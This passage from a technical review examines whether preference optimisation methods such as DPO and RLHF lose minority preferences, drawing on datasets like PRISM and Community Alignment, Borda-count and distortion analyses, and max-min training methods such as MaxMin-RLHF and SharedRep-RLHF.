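PRISM participants chose their own topics, so differences between groups reflect both taste and topic. Older participants, for instance, talked more about elections and travel. If a tuned model has low margins on their pairs, it may have failed to learn what older people like, or it may be bad at travel questions. Community Alignment reduces this problem by giving many annotators the same opening prompts.

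Tests built on these datasets often use only part of them. Imai and colleagues use only the English comparisons in Community Alignment, about a third of the total. They evaluate on 425 examples per dataset, so a group that supplied 5% of the data would have about 21 examples. On PRISM, they report results by age, education and conversation type, although conversation type describes the prompt rather than the person.

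Real annotators can reveal only preferences that the available answers let them express. Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured this limit using two broad dimensions from the World Values Survey, which contrast traditional values with secular ones and survival (economic and physical security) with self-expression. When models generated four answers to an everyday prompt in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned traditional, and 30% contained one that leaned towards survival.

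To test whether this affects training, they had GPT-4o choose whichever answer to each of PRISM's prompts better fitted a given value, then tuned models on those choices. With PRISM's original answers, the tuned models beat the untuned ones at a rate close to chance. When a single model was instead told to write four answers representing diverse values, win rates rose to around 70–90%. GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, so this isn't evidence about human satisfaction. It does suggest that a model tuned on PRISM could fail a group because the dataset never offered the group's members what they wanted, which reweighting the groups wouldn't fix. Community Alignment uses the more varied answers.

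### Do demographic labels track preferences?

Demographic groups only partly explain why annotators disagree, and how much they explain depends on the subject. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, gender, race, age and politics influence labels in socially charged tasks such as judging toxicity, but demographics don't consistently explain who disagrees in less charged tasks. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) similarly suggests that individual preferences may drive more of the variation than group effects in some datasets.

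Groups can differ on average and still be of little use for predicting what individuals prefer. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men prefer response A to response B. Two randomly chosen women would disagree 48% of the time, and two men, or a woman and a man, would disagree 50% of the time. Countries also seem to be divided internally. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that every country had substantial numbers of people in all four combinations of the two value dimensions.

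In *PRISM-X*, giving a model a user's demographics, sometimes with a summary of their past feedback, didn't help. Participants chose that model's opening answer 17.7% of the time, against 22.0% for the generic model. Much of the gap seems to come from that model's shorter answers, so the result is weak evidence about demographics themselves. Tuning on each person's own feedback scored only 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale than tuning on everyone's pooled feedback. The participants' tastes may have been fairly similar, or there may have been too little data per person to learn the differences.

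If labels track preferences badly, worst-group accuracy may show gaps that are only noise, since the lowest of several noisy scores will look bad even if the groups are the same. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed considerably between random samples of 100 people. A change in one region's ranking therefore means little unless it is larger than a random sample of the same size would produce.

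Worst-group accuracy can also fail to show that a model has lost a minority preference. Suppose 20% of people in every age group prefer short answers, and the model always sides with the other 80%. Its accuracy is 80% in every age group, so there is no gap between groups, even though the model fails everyone who prefers short answers.

### Groups inferred from the comparisons

One way around bad labels is to look for groups in the choices themselves. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that this can be impossible with the usual kind of data. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, such as its relevance and style:

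r(x, y) = b · ψ(x, y)

where ψ(x, y) lists the features and b lists how much the person values each one. Suppose half of users have weights b and the other half have −b, so each half likes what the other dislikes. For responses A and B, let d = b · (ψ(x, A) − ψ(x, B)) be the difference in reward for the first half. Then

P(A chosen over B) = ½ σ(d) + ½ σ(−d) = ½

because σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d). Every pair splits 50/50 whatever b is. A population that doesn't care about any of the features would also split 50/50, so if each user makes only one choice, even infinitely many users can't reveal which population is which.

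Adding a third option can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 0 and −2 to the first half of the population, and −2, 0 and 2 to the second. If people choose an option with probability proportional to e^reward, the population picks A 44% of the time, B 12% and C 44%. Indifferent people would pick each a third of the time. B's low share reveals the two groups because B is rarely anyone's favourite, a pattern that comparisons between two options can't show.

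One set of three isn't enough, since a united population that disliked some other feature of B could produce the same percentages. Chidambaram and colleagues rely on an econometric theorem from 2012, which shows that one choice per user identifies the distribution of b if

- each choice is among at least three options;
- the distribution of b doesn't have very heavy tails;
- the options' features vary freely over some region around zero;
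- people's weights are independent of the features of the options they see.

PRISM probably violates the last condition, because people wrote their own prompts and, after the first turn, saw answers only from the model they had rated highest.

The impossibility proof covers one binary choice per person. More can be learned if people make several choices and the dataset records who made each one. In the example of two opposed halves, if each user makes two comparisons with d = 2, their two choices will point in the same direction 79% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone is indifferent. Two choices per person can therefore reveal that opposed groups exist, although they may not be enough to recover the groups' exact preferences. The paper shows that many varied binary choices can identify a person's b, but the number required grows with the number of features. PRISM's median of 19 comparisons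 per person is far too few to do this for a realistic reward model, but it is still much better than one, which is a good reason for datasets to keep annotator IDs.

To find groups in practice, Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO, which trains several copies of a model. It estimates how likely each user is to belong to each copy's group, given how well that copy predicts the user's choices. It then retrains each copy with DPO, weighting users by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. (A further stage, which a later section covers, merges the copies into one model.)

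They tested EM-DPO on simulated users with three personalities, each making one choice between short phrases such as "act wild and crazy". P1 likes phrases that suggest openness and extraversion and dislikes neurotic ones. P2 is its exact opposite. P3 likes conscientious and agreeable phrases. P1 and P2 each make up 30% of users and P3 makes up 40%. Accuracy for each personality is that of whichever copy suits it best:

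| Training | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, true personalities known | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| Ordinary DPO, one model | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |

The third option helped the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts. For P3, binary data did slightly better (0.651 against 0.634), and ordinary DPO did better than either. This makes sense because the opposed choices of P1 and P2 cancel out in the pooled data, leaving mostly P3's preference.

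The evidence for the third option is suggestive but not strong. The paper lists 256 evaluation examples, and if each accuracy was measured on that many, its standard error is about 3 percentage points. P3's 1.7-point difference could easily be noise, and even P1's 6.9-point gain isn't conclusive. A choice among three also carries more information than a choice between two, which might explain part of the gain. Even with three options, EM-DPO improved on guessing by only about a third as much as training with known personalities did for P1 and P2.

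Inferred groups may also not match any real ones. Chidambaram and colleagues chose four clusters as the best setting, although the simulation had three personalities. They picked that number using validation data from each known group, which a developer with unlabelled annotators wouldn't have.

### A minority view or a mistake?

An annotator who disagrees with everyone else may hold a minority view or may have made a mistake. Suppose all annotators share one view but each independently makes a mistake 10% of the time. With three annotators per item, 24% of items would have exactly one dissenter. With ten annotators, four or more would dissent on only about 1% of items. The Community Alignment prompts with at least ten annotators are therefore much better for separating minority views from mistakes than datasets with two or three labels per item.

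*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each social media post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their label. On posts where annotators split between hateful and offensive, 73.1% of the pairs who disagreed had highlighted substantially overlapping words, sometimes exactly the same ones. This suggests that they read the post in the same way but had different thresholds for calling it hateful. It doesn't rule out mistakes, since a careless annotator can highlight an obvious slur and still pick the wrong label. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate real differences from noise with only three labels per post and no demographic data.

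The most direct way to check whether an annotator really holds a minority preference is to ask them again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that an annotator may prefer one response, prefer the other, or have no real preference, and that a single recorded choice can't distinguish these cases. It proposes repeating questions while varying such things as the wording and the order of the responses. A person with a minority view should keep choosing the same response, while someone who has no preference, or always picks the one on the left, should not. Human labels are unstable enough for this to matter, and if each question were asked only once, that instability would be counted as disagreement.

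## Does ordinary preference optimisation lose minority preferences?

Ordinary preference optimisation often loses minority preferences, though how much it loses varies a lot between tests. The simplest reason is that the majority outvotes the minority, as in the 80/20 example. Minority preferences can also be lost because pairwise comparisons record little about how much people care, or because of which responses the annotators happened to compare.

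### DPO ranks responses by Borda count

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study a population with several types of user, each with its own reward function. They argue that a single model serving everyone should maximise the average reward across users, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Given enough data, DPO instead ranks responses by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count here is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative from the dataset.

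To see why, let p(y, y′) be the share of annotators who choose y over y′, let D(y′) be how often y′ appears as the alternative, and let r(y) be the reward implied by the tuned model. Training stops changing r(y) when the model's predicted win rate for y matches the actual one:

Σ D(y′) σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ D(y′) p(y, y′)

The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher implied reward. The resulting ranking matches the true rewards if everyone has the same reward function, but may not match the average reward if people's reward functions differ.

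Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader, who want summaries of different lengths. The last two rows below add what a fully trained model would write if β were 0.1 and the reference model produced each length equally often.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
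| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |
| Output if training maximises average reward | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| Output after DPO | 32% | 36% | 32% |

Medium has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. Types A and C each choose medium over short 73% of the time, because they value it 1 unit more. Type B values short 3 units more than medium, but chooses short only 95% of the time. Probabilities can't go above 100%, so a preference three times as strong has much less than three times the influence.

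This can make a minority's strong objection almost invisible. In another of the paper's examples, 90% of people prefer response 2 to response 1 by 0.5 units, while the other 10% find response 2 offensive and value it 10.5 units less than response 1. Response 1 has the higher average reward, but response 2 wins 56% of the pooled comparisons. With the same β and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, a DPO-trained model would produce response 2 92% of the time. Response 2 would still win 56% of comparisons if the minority valued it only 3 units less than response 1.

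These examples assume that a unit of reward means the same thing for everyone, which is as debatable here as it was for regret.

Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Suppose half of users value response 1 at 6 and response 2 at 1, and the other half value them at 3 and 9. Response 2 has the higher average reward, and DPO ranks it first if these are the only two responses. Adding a third response that everyone values at 2 raises response 1's Borda count to 0.62, against 0.55 for response 2, so DPO now ranks response 1 first. The users who preferred response 2 lose out because of a response that is nobody's favourite. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the result already assumes unlimited data.

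Shirali and colleagues found a similar effect in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Borda count ranked the third of the four listed answers highest, although it was only the second or third choice among Republicans, Democrats and people who gave neither affiliation. A different answer ranked highest after a moderate change in how often each answer appeared as the alternative. They selected this question from many, so the result shows that the problem can occur with real opinions, but not how common it is.

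### How large can the loss be?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, examine the worst case. They define a method's distortion as

(highest achievable average utility) / (average utility under the tuned model)

for whichever population makes this ratio largest. Utility here plays the role of reward. The results depend on how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. Call this sharpness s (the paper writes β, but it isn't the β in DPO).

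When s is large and there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about s. Nash learning from human feedback, which searches for a model that no rival would beat in pairwise comparisons, guarantees about s/2, the best any method can guarantee. With the penalty, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with s or even have no upper limit, depending on how the developer samples the pairs.

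Distortion can hurt a minority. Suppose, for example, that 10% of people value response A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 90% value A at 0 and B at 0.023. If s is 10, the minority almost always chooses A, and the nearly indifferent majority chooses B 56% of the time. B therefore wins 50.2% of all comparisons. A model that always gives B provides an average utility of 0.021, while one that always gives A provides 0.1, almost five times as much.

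However, distortion is based on averages, so a low value doesn't guarantee that every group does well. A very small group could lose everything it wanted while barely changing the average.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on an individual group's alignment gap, their near-equivalent of regret, for a model trained on the pooled reward. They measure the difference between two groups' preferences on a scale from 0 (the groups choose identically) to 1 (they always choose differently). The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population falls.

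The theorem covers a group only if that group differs from some other group by more than any third group does. It also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of a response's features. The paper's "impossibility result" is fairly narrow. It shows that a model trained on one pooled reward can't match each group's own best model. It doesn't rule out a shared model that does better than this one, and the film-review experiment described earlier found one.

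### Minority accuracy can fall quickly

Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the loss of minority preferences directly, in the reward-model experiment whose 1:1 and 10:1 results appeared earlier. GPT-4 simulated the two groups of users. The full results show how the loss changes as the minority's share shrinks. The last column gives an average weighted by group size.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Reported total | Weighted by group size |
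|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

A developer who looked only at the weighted average would miss the minority's loss of 28 percentage points.

About three-quarters of that loss had already happened at 2:1, when the minority still made up a third of users. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.004, which suggests 250 test pairs per group. If so, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points. The first drop is much too large to be noise, but the later drops from 0.488 to 0.452 and from 0.452 to 0.420 could be noise.

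Accuracy on the majority's pairs was only 5 points higher at 10:1 than at 1:1, a much smaller change than the minority's loss. At 1:1, a single reward model correctly ordered 67% of one group's pairs and 70% of the other's, so serving the majority well didn't require such a large loss in accuracy for the minority.

The minority's accuracy may have fallen partly because the model was trained on fewer of its comparisons. But a model that had learned nothing relevant to the minority would score about 0.5, and this one scored 0.42 at 10:1, so it seems to have learned majority preferences that were wrong for the minority.

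The loss also seems to have affected generated text. The researchers used pooled reward models to train the language model Tulu2-7B for three pairs of simulated groups. When GPT-4 judged the responses by the minority's preferences, the trained models' win rates against the original were 52–54% at a 1:1 ratio and 45–46% at 10:1. The comparisons used only 50 prompts, so none of these figures is clearly different from 50%, but the win rate fell for all three pairs. This experiment used RLHF, so it isn't direct evidence about DPO.

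### Margins during and after DPO

Yao and colleagues tested DPO itself by training GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B. Margins were negative and kept falling on pairs where the chosen response expressed the least common opinion.

A negative margin doesn't necessarily mean that training went wrong. In the 80/20 example, a model that has learned the split perfectly has a margin of −1.386 on the minority's pairs. The margin starts at 0, so it has to fall during training to reach that value.

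Yao and colleagues also found stronger evidence of a loss. The gap between the distribution of opinions that the models expressed and the distribution in the survey grew significantly during DPO, so the models were doing more than learning that some opinions are rarer than others. The growing gap fits the earlier calculation, in which a low β turns a modest majority into near-certainty in the output.

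A model can have a good overall win rate and still have weak margins for small groups. Imai and colleagues found that, among real annotators in both PRISM and Community Alignment, education groups with fewer comparisons tended to have margins below the micro and macro averages. Yet the DPO models, both based on Llama-3.2-1B, beat the fine-tuned models they started from 65% of the time on PRISM and 71% on Community Alignment, with a GPT-4 model as judge.

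But this evidence of a gap doesn't necessarily show that DPO caused a loss. The study doesn't report the groups' margins before DPO, so the small groups may have started out behind, and DPO might even have helped them.

### Tuning on one group at a time

With pooled training, it is hard to tell whether a model matches a group's preferences less well because other groups outvote it or because its preferences are harder to teach. Zhao and colleagues removed the first cause by training a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights) on each group's preferences alone. They measured how often a model favoured the group's most common answer on new questions.

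Averaged over four base models, every group's score improved but the gaps between groups grew, as mentioned earlier. The growth was statistically clear for politics, gender and marital status:

- Politics: the models already matched Democrats better than Republicans. Democrats also gained more, and the gap roughly doubled.
- Gender: the models initially matched men better, but women gained about three times as much and ended up ahead.
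- Marital status: the groups started almost level, and people who had never married ended up with the best match.

Since each adapter learned from only one group, outvoting can't explain these gaps. The base model may have been closer to some groups' views, or some groups may have had more consistent opinions. Zhao and colleagues suggest several explanations of this kind but don't test them. They trained each adapter only once, but the political and gender orderings were the same in all four base models. If these gaps carry over to pooled training, weighting every group equally wouldn't be enough to produce equal results.

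The study also measured the effect on a group left out of training. On questions where two groups' most common answers differed, the untuned models favoured each group's answer 29.1% of the time. After DPO on one group, they favoured that group's answer 40.6% of the time and the other group's 28.0%. This large gap came mostly from the trained group's gain, since the excluded group's score fell by only about 1 percentage point.

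In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with new human feedback. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts. They used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and repeated this with seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

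Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' feedback, and models trained on white participants' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Training on women's feedback instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Ali and colleagues describe these as differences of about 3 to 5 percentage points. So it matters whose feedback a developer uses, but the effects here were modest. The experiment doesn't show which model each group would have preferred, because one AI judge scored all the models by the same standard.

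The same study compared ways of handling disagreement before training. Most responses had two or more raters, and the raters disagreed at least slightly on 85% of those responses.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

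Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives and weakens alignment. Majority voting did much worse than keeping every rating, but keeping every rating also provides about three times as many labels. The full-agreement model was at a disadvantage because it could use only about 15% of the responses.

The average rating is a fairer comparison with majority voting, because both give one label per response. Averaging did much better, probably because it keeps some information about dissent and how strongly people felt. This is good evidence that majority voting discards useful information, but toxicity scores can't show whose preferences that information reflected.

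### Better average fit, fewer different answers

*Aligned but Flattened* tests for a related loss, in which a model matches people better on average but gives everyone similar answers. The study fine-tuned six models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, then had them answer survey questions as particular people from those countries. It used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, and didn't test DPO. The results therefore show a risk of tuning models on human opinions in general, but they don't prove that preference optimisation has this effect.

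Agreement with the real respondents rose in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. The study also scored diversity, meaning how much a model's answers differ when it plays people from different countries. Real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored 17.5 to 31.2 before fine-tuning and 0.5 to 10.6 after it.

The models also used fewer of the available answers. Before fine-tuning, they chose an average of 2.1 to 2.7 different options per question, compared with 3.6 for the human respondents. After fine-tuning, they chose 1.1 to 1.7. Most of the fine-tuned models picked the most popular human answer more often than people did.

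Flattening doesn't always favour the largest group. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 54% of respondents said "somewhat" and 27% said "not very much". Nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" every time. That answer sat between the other common ones, so it was never very far from what a respondent had said. The study's similarity score gives partial credit for nearby answers on such questions, so a model can score quite well this way while losing most of the variation in people's answers.

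### When pooled training does almost as well

The best counterexample comes from Chidambaram and colleagues, who compared ordinary DPO on pooled survey answers from four countries with separate DPO models trained using the true country labels.

| | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 15% | 20% | 30% | 35% |
| Accuracy, pooled DPO | 0.681 | 0.732 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
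| Accuracy, separate models | 0.703 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.779 |
| Margin, pooled DPO | 0.613 | 1.139 | 1.187 | 1.187 |
| Margin, separate models | 0.733 | 1.302 | 1.233 | 1.183 |

Pooling lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for Britain, the smallest group, and by 2.5 points for Pakistan, the largest. Mexico did slightly better with the pooled model. These differences are small and don't follow group size, so the accuracy results give little reason to think that pooling hurt the smaller groups in particular.

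The margins are less reassuring. Compared with the separate models, pooled DPO lowered the average margin by 16% for Britain, 13% for Indonesia and 4% for Mexico, and left Pakistan's about the same. The smaller the country's share of the data, the more its margin fell. With only four countries, this could be a coincidence, but outvoting would produce the same pattern. The pooled model may have ordered most British pairs correctly while learning weaker preferences about them.

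The regret results differ again. Pooled DPO had a regret of 3.18 for one of the four groups and at most 0.78 for the others. The paper's discussion implies that the high-regret group was Mexico, the only country whose accuracy improved with pooling. One possible reason for this mismatch is that the regret calculation used reward estimates from models trained on inferred groups, which may not match the countries exactly. Whatever the reason, we can safely conclude here only that pooling did little harm to accuracy.

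Pooling reduced accuracy far more in the same paper's personality test, by 23 points for one of the two opposed personalities and 26 for the other. The two were equally common, so their preferences cancelled out and neither dominated.

The main difference between the two tests is probably how often the groups disagreed. If a pooled model sides with the majority on a share d of a minority's pairs, and minority members choose the same response as each other with probability q on those pairs, then the minority's accuracy falls short of a separate model's by

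d × (2q − 1)

With q at 0.75, a minority that disagrees with the majority on 4% of pairs loses 2 points, about as much as Britain did, while a minority that disagrees on half of the pairs loses 25 points. People in different countries often agree that some survey answers are poor, and many pairs in the country test probably compare a popular answer with one of these. The two opposed personalities, by contrast, were designed to have opposite preferences.

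Borda counting also does less extra harm when preferences are mild. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B by 0.5 units and 20% prefer B by 1 unit. The average reward difference is 0.20 in favour of A, and DPO would learn almost the same margin, 0.21. The minority is still outvoted, but the margin reflects how strongly it prefers B. DPO's margin is no longer a good approximation of the average when some people feel very strongly, as in the example of the offensive response.

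A small drop in overall accuracy can therefore hide complete failure on the few questions where a minority disagrees. If only 4% of pairs are contested, a model can get all of them wrong for the minority and its overall score will barely drop. Researchers can check for this by reporting accuracy separately for pairs on which the groups' usual choices differ, as Zhao and colleagues did with their survey questions.

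## What happens when training maximises the reward of the worst-off group?

Ordinary training maximises an average, in which a small group counts for little. Max-min training maximises a minimum instead. Chakraborty and colleagues took the idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. The rule holds that a society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible. In their method, MaxMin-RLHF, groups of annotators take the place of individuals, and training looks for the model π that maximises

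min over groups u of (average r_u) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r_u is group u's reward, averaged over prompts and the model's own responses. The last term is the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model π₀. Group sizes don't appear in the formula, so a group with 1% of the annotators gets the same protection as a group with 50%.

Suppose a developer has to choose between two models, and the minority is 20% of the population:

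| | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | **0.84** | 0.2 |
| Model 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.66 | **0.5** |

Average-case training leads to Model 1 and max-min training to Model 2. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves a general version of this for different weightings of a model's objectives, rather than for groups of people. Suppose switching models lowers the reward of a minority with share ε by Δ and raises everyone else's by Δ. The average rises by (1 − 2ε)Δ, which is positive for any minority smaller than half. If the minority was already the worst-off group, the minimum falls by Δ. In the table, Δ is 0.3, so switching from Model 2 to Model 1 raises the average by 0.18 and lowers the minimum by 0.3.

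Trying to make groups equal can lead to the levelling down described earlier, as *Minimax Group Fairness Algorithms and Experiments* (2021) also warns. Max-min training doesn't create this incentive, because hurting a better-off group never raises the minimum by itself. But helping a better-off group doesn't raise the minimum either, so apart from the penalty, rewards of 0.5 and 0.6 score the same as rewards of 0.5 and 0.9.

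### How MaxMin-RLHF works

The method has two loops. The first finds the groups and learns what each one wants, and the second trains the language model.

1. Start with several reward models, one for each cluster of annotators that the developer expects to find.
2. Assign each annotator to the cluster whose reward model best predicts that person's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons from its own cluster. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the clusters settle.
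4. Have the language model write responses, and find the group whose reward model gives them the lowest average reward.
5. Update the language model to raise that group's reward, while keeping the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Repeat steps 4 and 5.

In step 2, the "best" reward model for an annotator is the one whose predicted probabilities for the annotator's choices have the highest product. Suppose an annotator made three comparisons. If the first model gave the annotator's choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the product is 0.224. If the second gave them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the product is 0.135, so the annotator joins the first cluster. In EM-DPO, described earlier, an annotator can instead belong partly to several clusters. A developer who already knows the groups can skip the clustering and fit one reward model to each.

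Step 5 uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model in small updates. The group with the lowest reward can change after any update. If the minority starts out lowest, the model moves towards the minority's preferences until the majority has the lowest reward, and then moves back. The two rewards should end up nearly equal when the groups want opposite things, but both can keep rising when one response can satisfy both groups.

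Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that delivers goods to two groups on a grid. A group's reward is zero unless the robot visits it, so the minimum reward stays at zero until the robot visits both, even if one group values a visit far more than the other.

Step 4 is the weak point because it compares rewards between groups whose reward scales have no fixed zero point. Adding a constant to one group's rewards could change which group gets the next update. The same problem came up earlier with regret.

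Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) acknowledge this problem in *SharedRep-RLHF*, a follow-up to MaxMin-RLHF. They assume that each group's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and argue that this restricts the rewards enough to make comparisons between groups well defined. The comparisons may then be mathematically sound, but a zero point set by a modelling assumption needn't represent the same level of satisfaction for both groups.

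The result also depends on how annotators are clustered. Since a cluster's size gives it no extra weight, a handful of eccentric or careless annotators could steer the whole model if they were put in their own cluster, though they would have little effect in average-case training.

### The film-review test

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2 with the two film-review groups described earlier. The majority's pairs made up 80% of the data, and a sentiment classifier chose the more positive review in each. In the minority's pairs, the preferred review was always the shorter one. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on IMDb film reviews, then used the fine-tuned model as the starting point for both the reward models and the language model.

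Only max-min training produced reviews that suited both groups. The researchers scored the reviews with the same sentiment and length measures that defined the groups, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

It was a favourable case, though. The two preferences were compatible, and "shorter is better" is so simple that a reward model could probably learn it from relatively few comparisons. The minority was also fairly large, at a fifth of the data.

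### The Tulu2-7B test

The second experiment used Tulu2-7B and the three pairs of GPT-4-simulated groups mentioned earlier. The researchers gave GPT-4 an instruction for each group:

- P1: the majority wants answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the minority wants answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand.
- P2: the majority wants concise answers, and the minority wants very informative ones with all the background.
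- P3: the majority wants friendly, funny answers, and the minority wants unfriendly ones.

Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The clustering step sorted all of them correctly after four rounds, which is encouraging. Real annotators would be much harder to sort, though, because every simulated user in a group followed the same instruction and the researchers looked for two clusters, which was the correct number.

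The table gives percentage win rates against the original Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 judging by each group's preferences. The ratios are of majority to minority users in the data for the single reward model.

| Training | P1 majority | P1 minority | P2 majority | P2 minority | P3 majority | P3 minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| One reward model, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
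| One reward model, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

Max-min training had the highest minority win rate in all three pairs, and the majority's win rate stayed close to the best baseline's. All the baselines use RLHF with a single reward model and PPO, so the experiment doesn't show how max-min training compares with DPO.

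The preprint's abstract reports an improvement of over 33% in the minority's win rate. This appears to be the P1 result, where the minority's win rate was 60.00% with max-min training and 45.08% with the 10:1 baseline, a gain of 14.9 percentage points, or 33% relative to the baseline. The relative gains were 22% on P2 and 23% on P3, or about 10 points each. The preprint also reports an average improvement of more than 16% in win rates. Relative to the 10:1 baselines, the average of the two groups' win rates rose by 17% on P1, but only 11% on P2 and 12% on P3. The abstract that Chakraborty and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICML contains neither figure.

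A bigger problem is that the 15-point difference combines two changes. The researchers seem to have trained the max-min model only on an even mix of 30 users from each group, while the 10:1 baseline used heavily skewed data. Against the baseline with the same 1:1 mix, the minority gained much less:

| | Gain over 10:1 baseline | Gain over 1:1 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| P1 minority | 14.9 points | 8.0 points |
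| P2 minority | 10.0 points | 2.0 points |
| P3 minority | 10.6 points | 2.9 points |

The right-hand column is the fairer test of the method. With only 50 test prompts, the gains on P2 and P3 could easily be noise. A more basic problem is that neither group was a minority in the even mix. In a 10:1 mix of the same 60 users, the minority's reward model would have had comparisons from only five or six people to train on. The experiment can't show how well max-min training would have protected that minority.

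The groups may also have been less opposed than their instructions suggest. If two groups always preferred opposite responses, their win rates for any model would add up to 100%. For the max-min models, they add up to 118% on P1, 111% on P2 and 113% on P3. The tuned models must have improved in some way that GPT-4 rewarded under both instructions, perhaps by giving generally better answers. So win rates above 50% for both groups don't mean that max-min training resolved a direct conflict between them.

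### Max-min training needs enough minority data

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of 1% to 20%. As the minority shrank, max-min training produced reviews that suited it less and less. Its scores approached parity with the majority's only when its share was about 20%, the same as in the original experiment. The researchers also trained an "oracle" model on the groups' true rewards, and at small shares the minority did much worse under ordinary max-min training than under the oracle. Both models used the max-min objective, so the gap came from what the reward models had learned rather than from the objective itself.

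In MaxMin-RLHF, each reward model learns only from its own group's comparisons. With N_u comparisons from group u and a reward model that combines d features, the theoretical limit on the reward model's error is roughly proportional to

√(d / N_u)

In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 20% minority would supply 2,000, a 5% minority 500 and a 1% minority 100. The limit on the error is twice as large for the 5% minority as for the 20% minority, and 4.5 times as large for the 1% minority as for the 20% minority.

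Max-min training can make such errors more damaging. In average-case training, a 1% group has little influence, so mistakes about what its members want matter little. Under the max-min objective, the same group can determine every update for as long as it has the lowest estimated reward. Training then strongly optimises the language model against a reward model that may be badly wrong.

The formula depends on how many comparisons the minority supplied, not on its share of the total. A minority that supplied 1% of a million comparisons supplied 10,000, which might be plenty. So 20% isn't a general threshold, and a developer would do better to ask how many comparisons the smallest group supplied and how complicated its preferences are.

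Even with good reward models, it can be hard to tell which group is worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues derive how many comparisons are enough to identify it. This number grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the worst-off group and the group closest to it. They measure the gap by how varied each group's ideal responses would be, not by reward directly. Halving the gap multiplies the number of comparisons by about 16. Training may need fewer in practice, because the derived number is sufficient but may not be necessary.

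### Learning shared preferences from everyone

SharedRep-RLHF keeps the max-min objective but changes how the reward models learn. Groups that disagree about some things usually agree about others. For example, two groups might want answers of different lengths but both want correct answers. The majority's comparisons can then help the developer learn what the minority considers a good answer.

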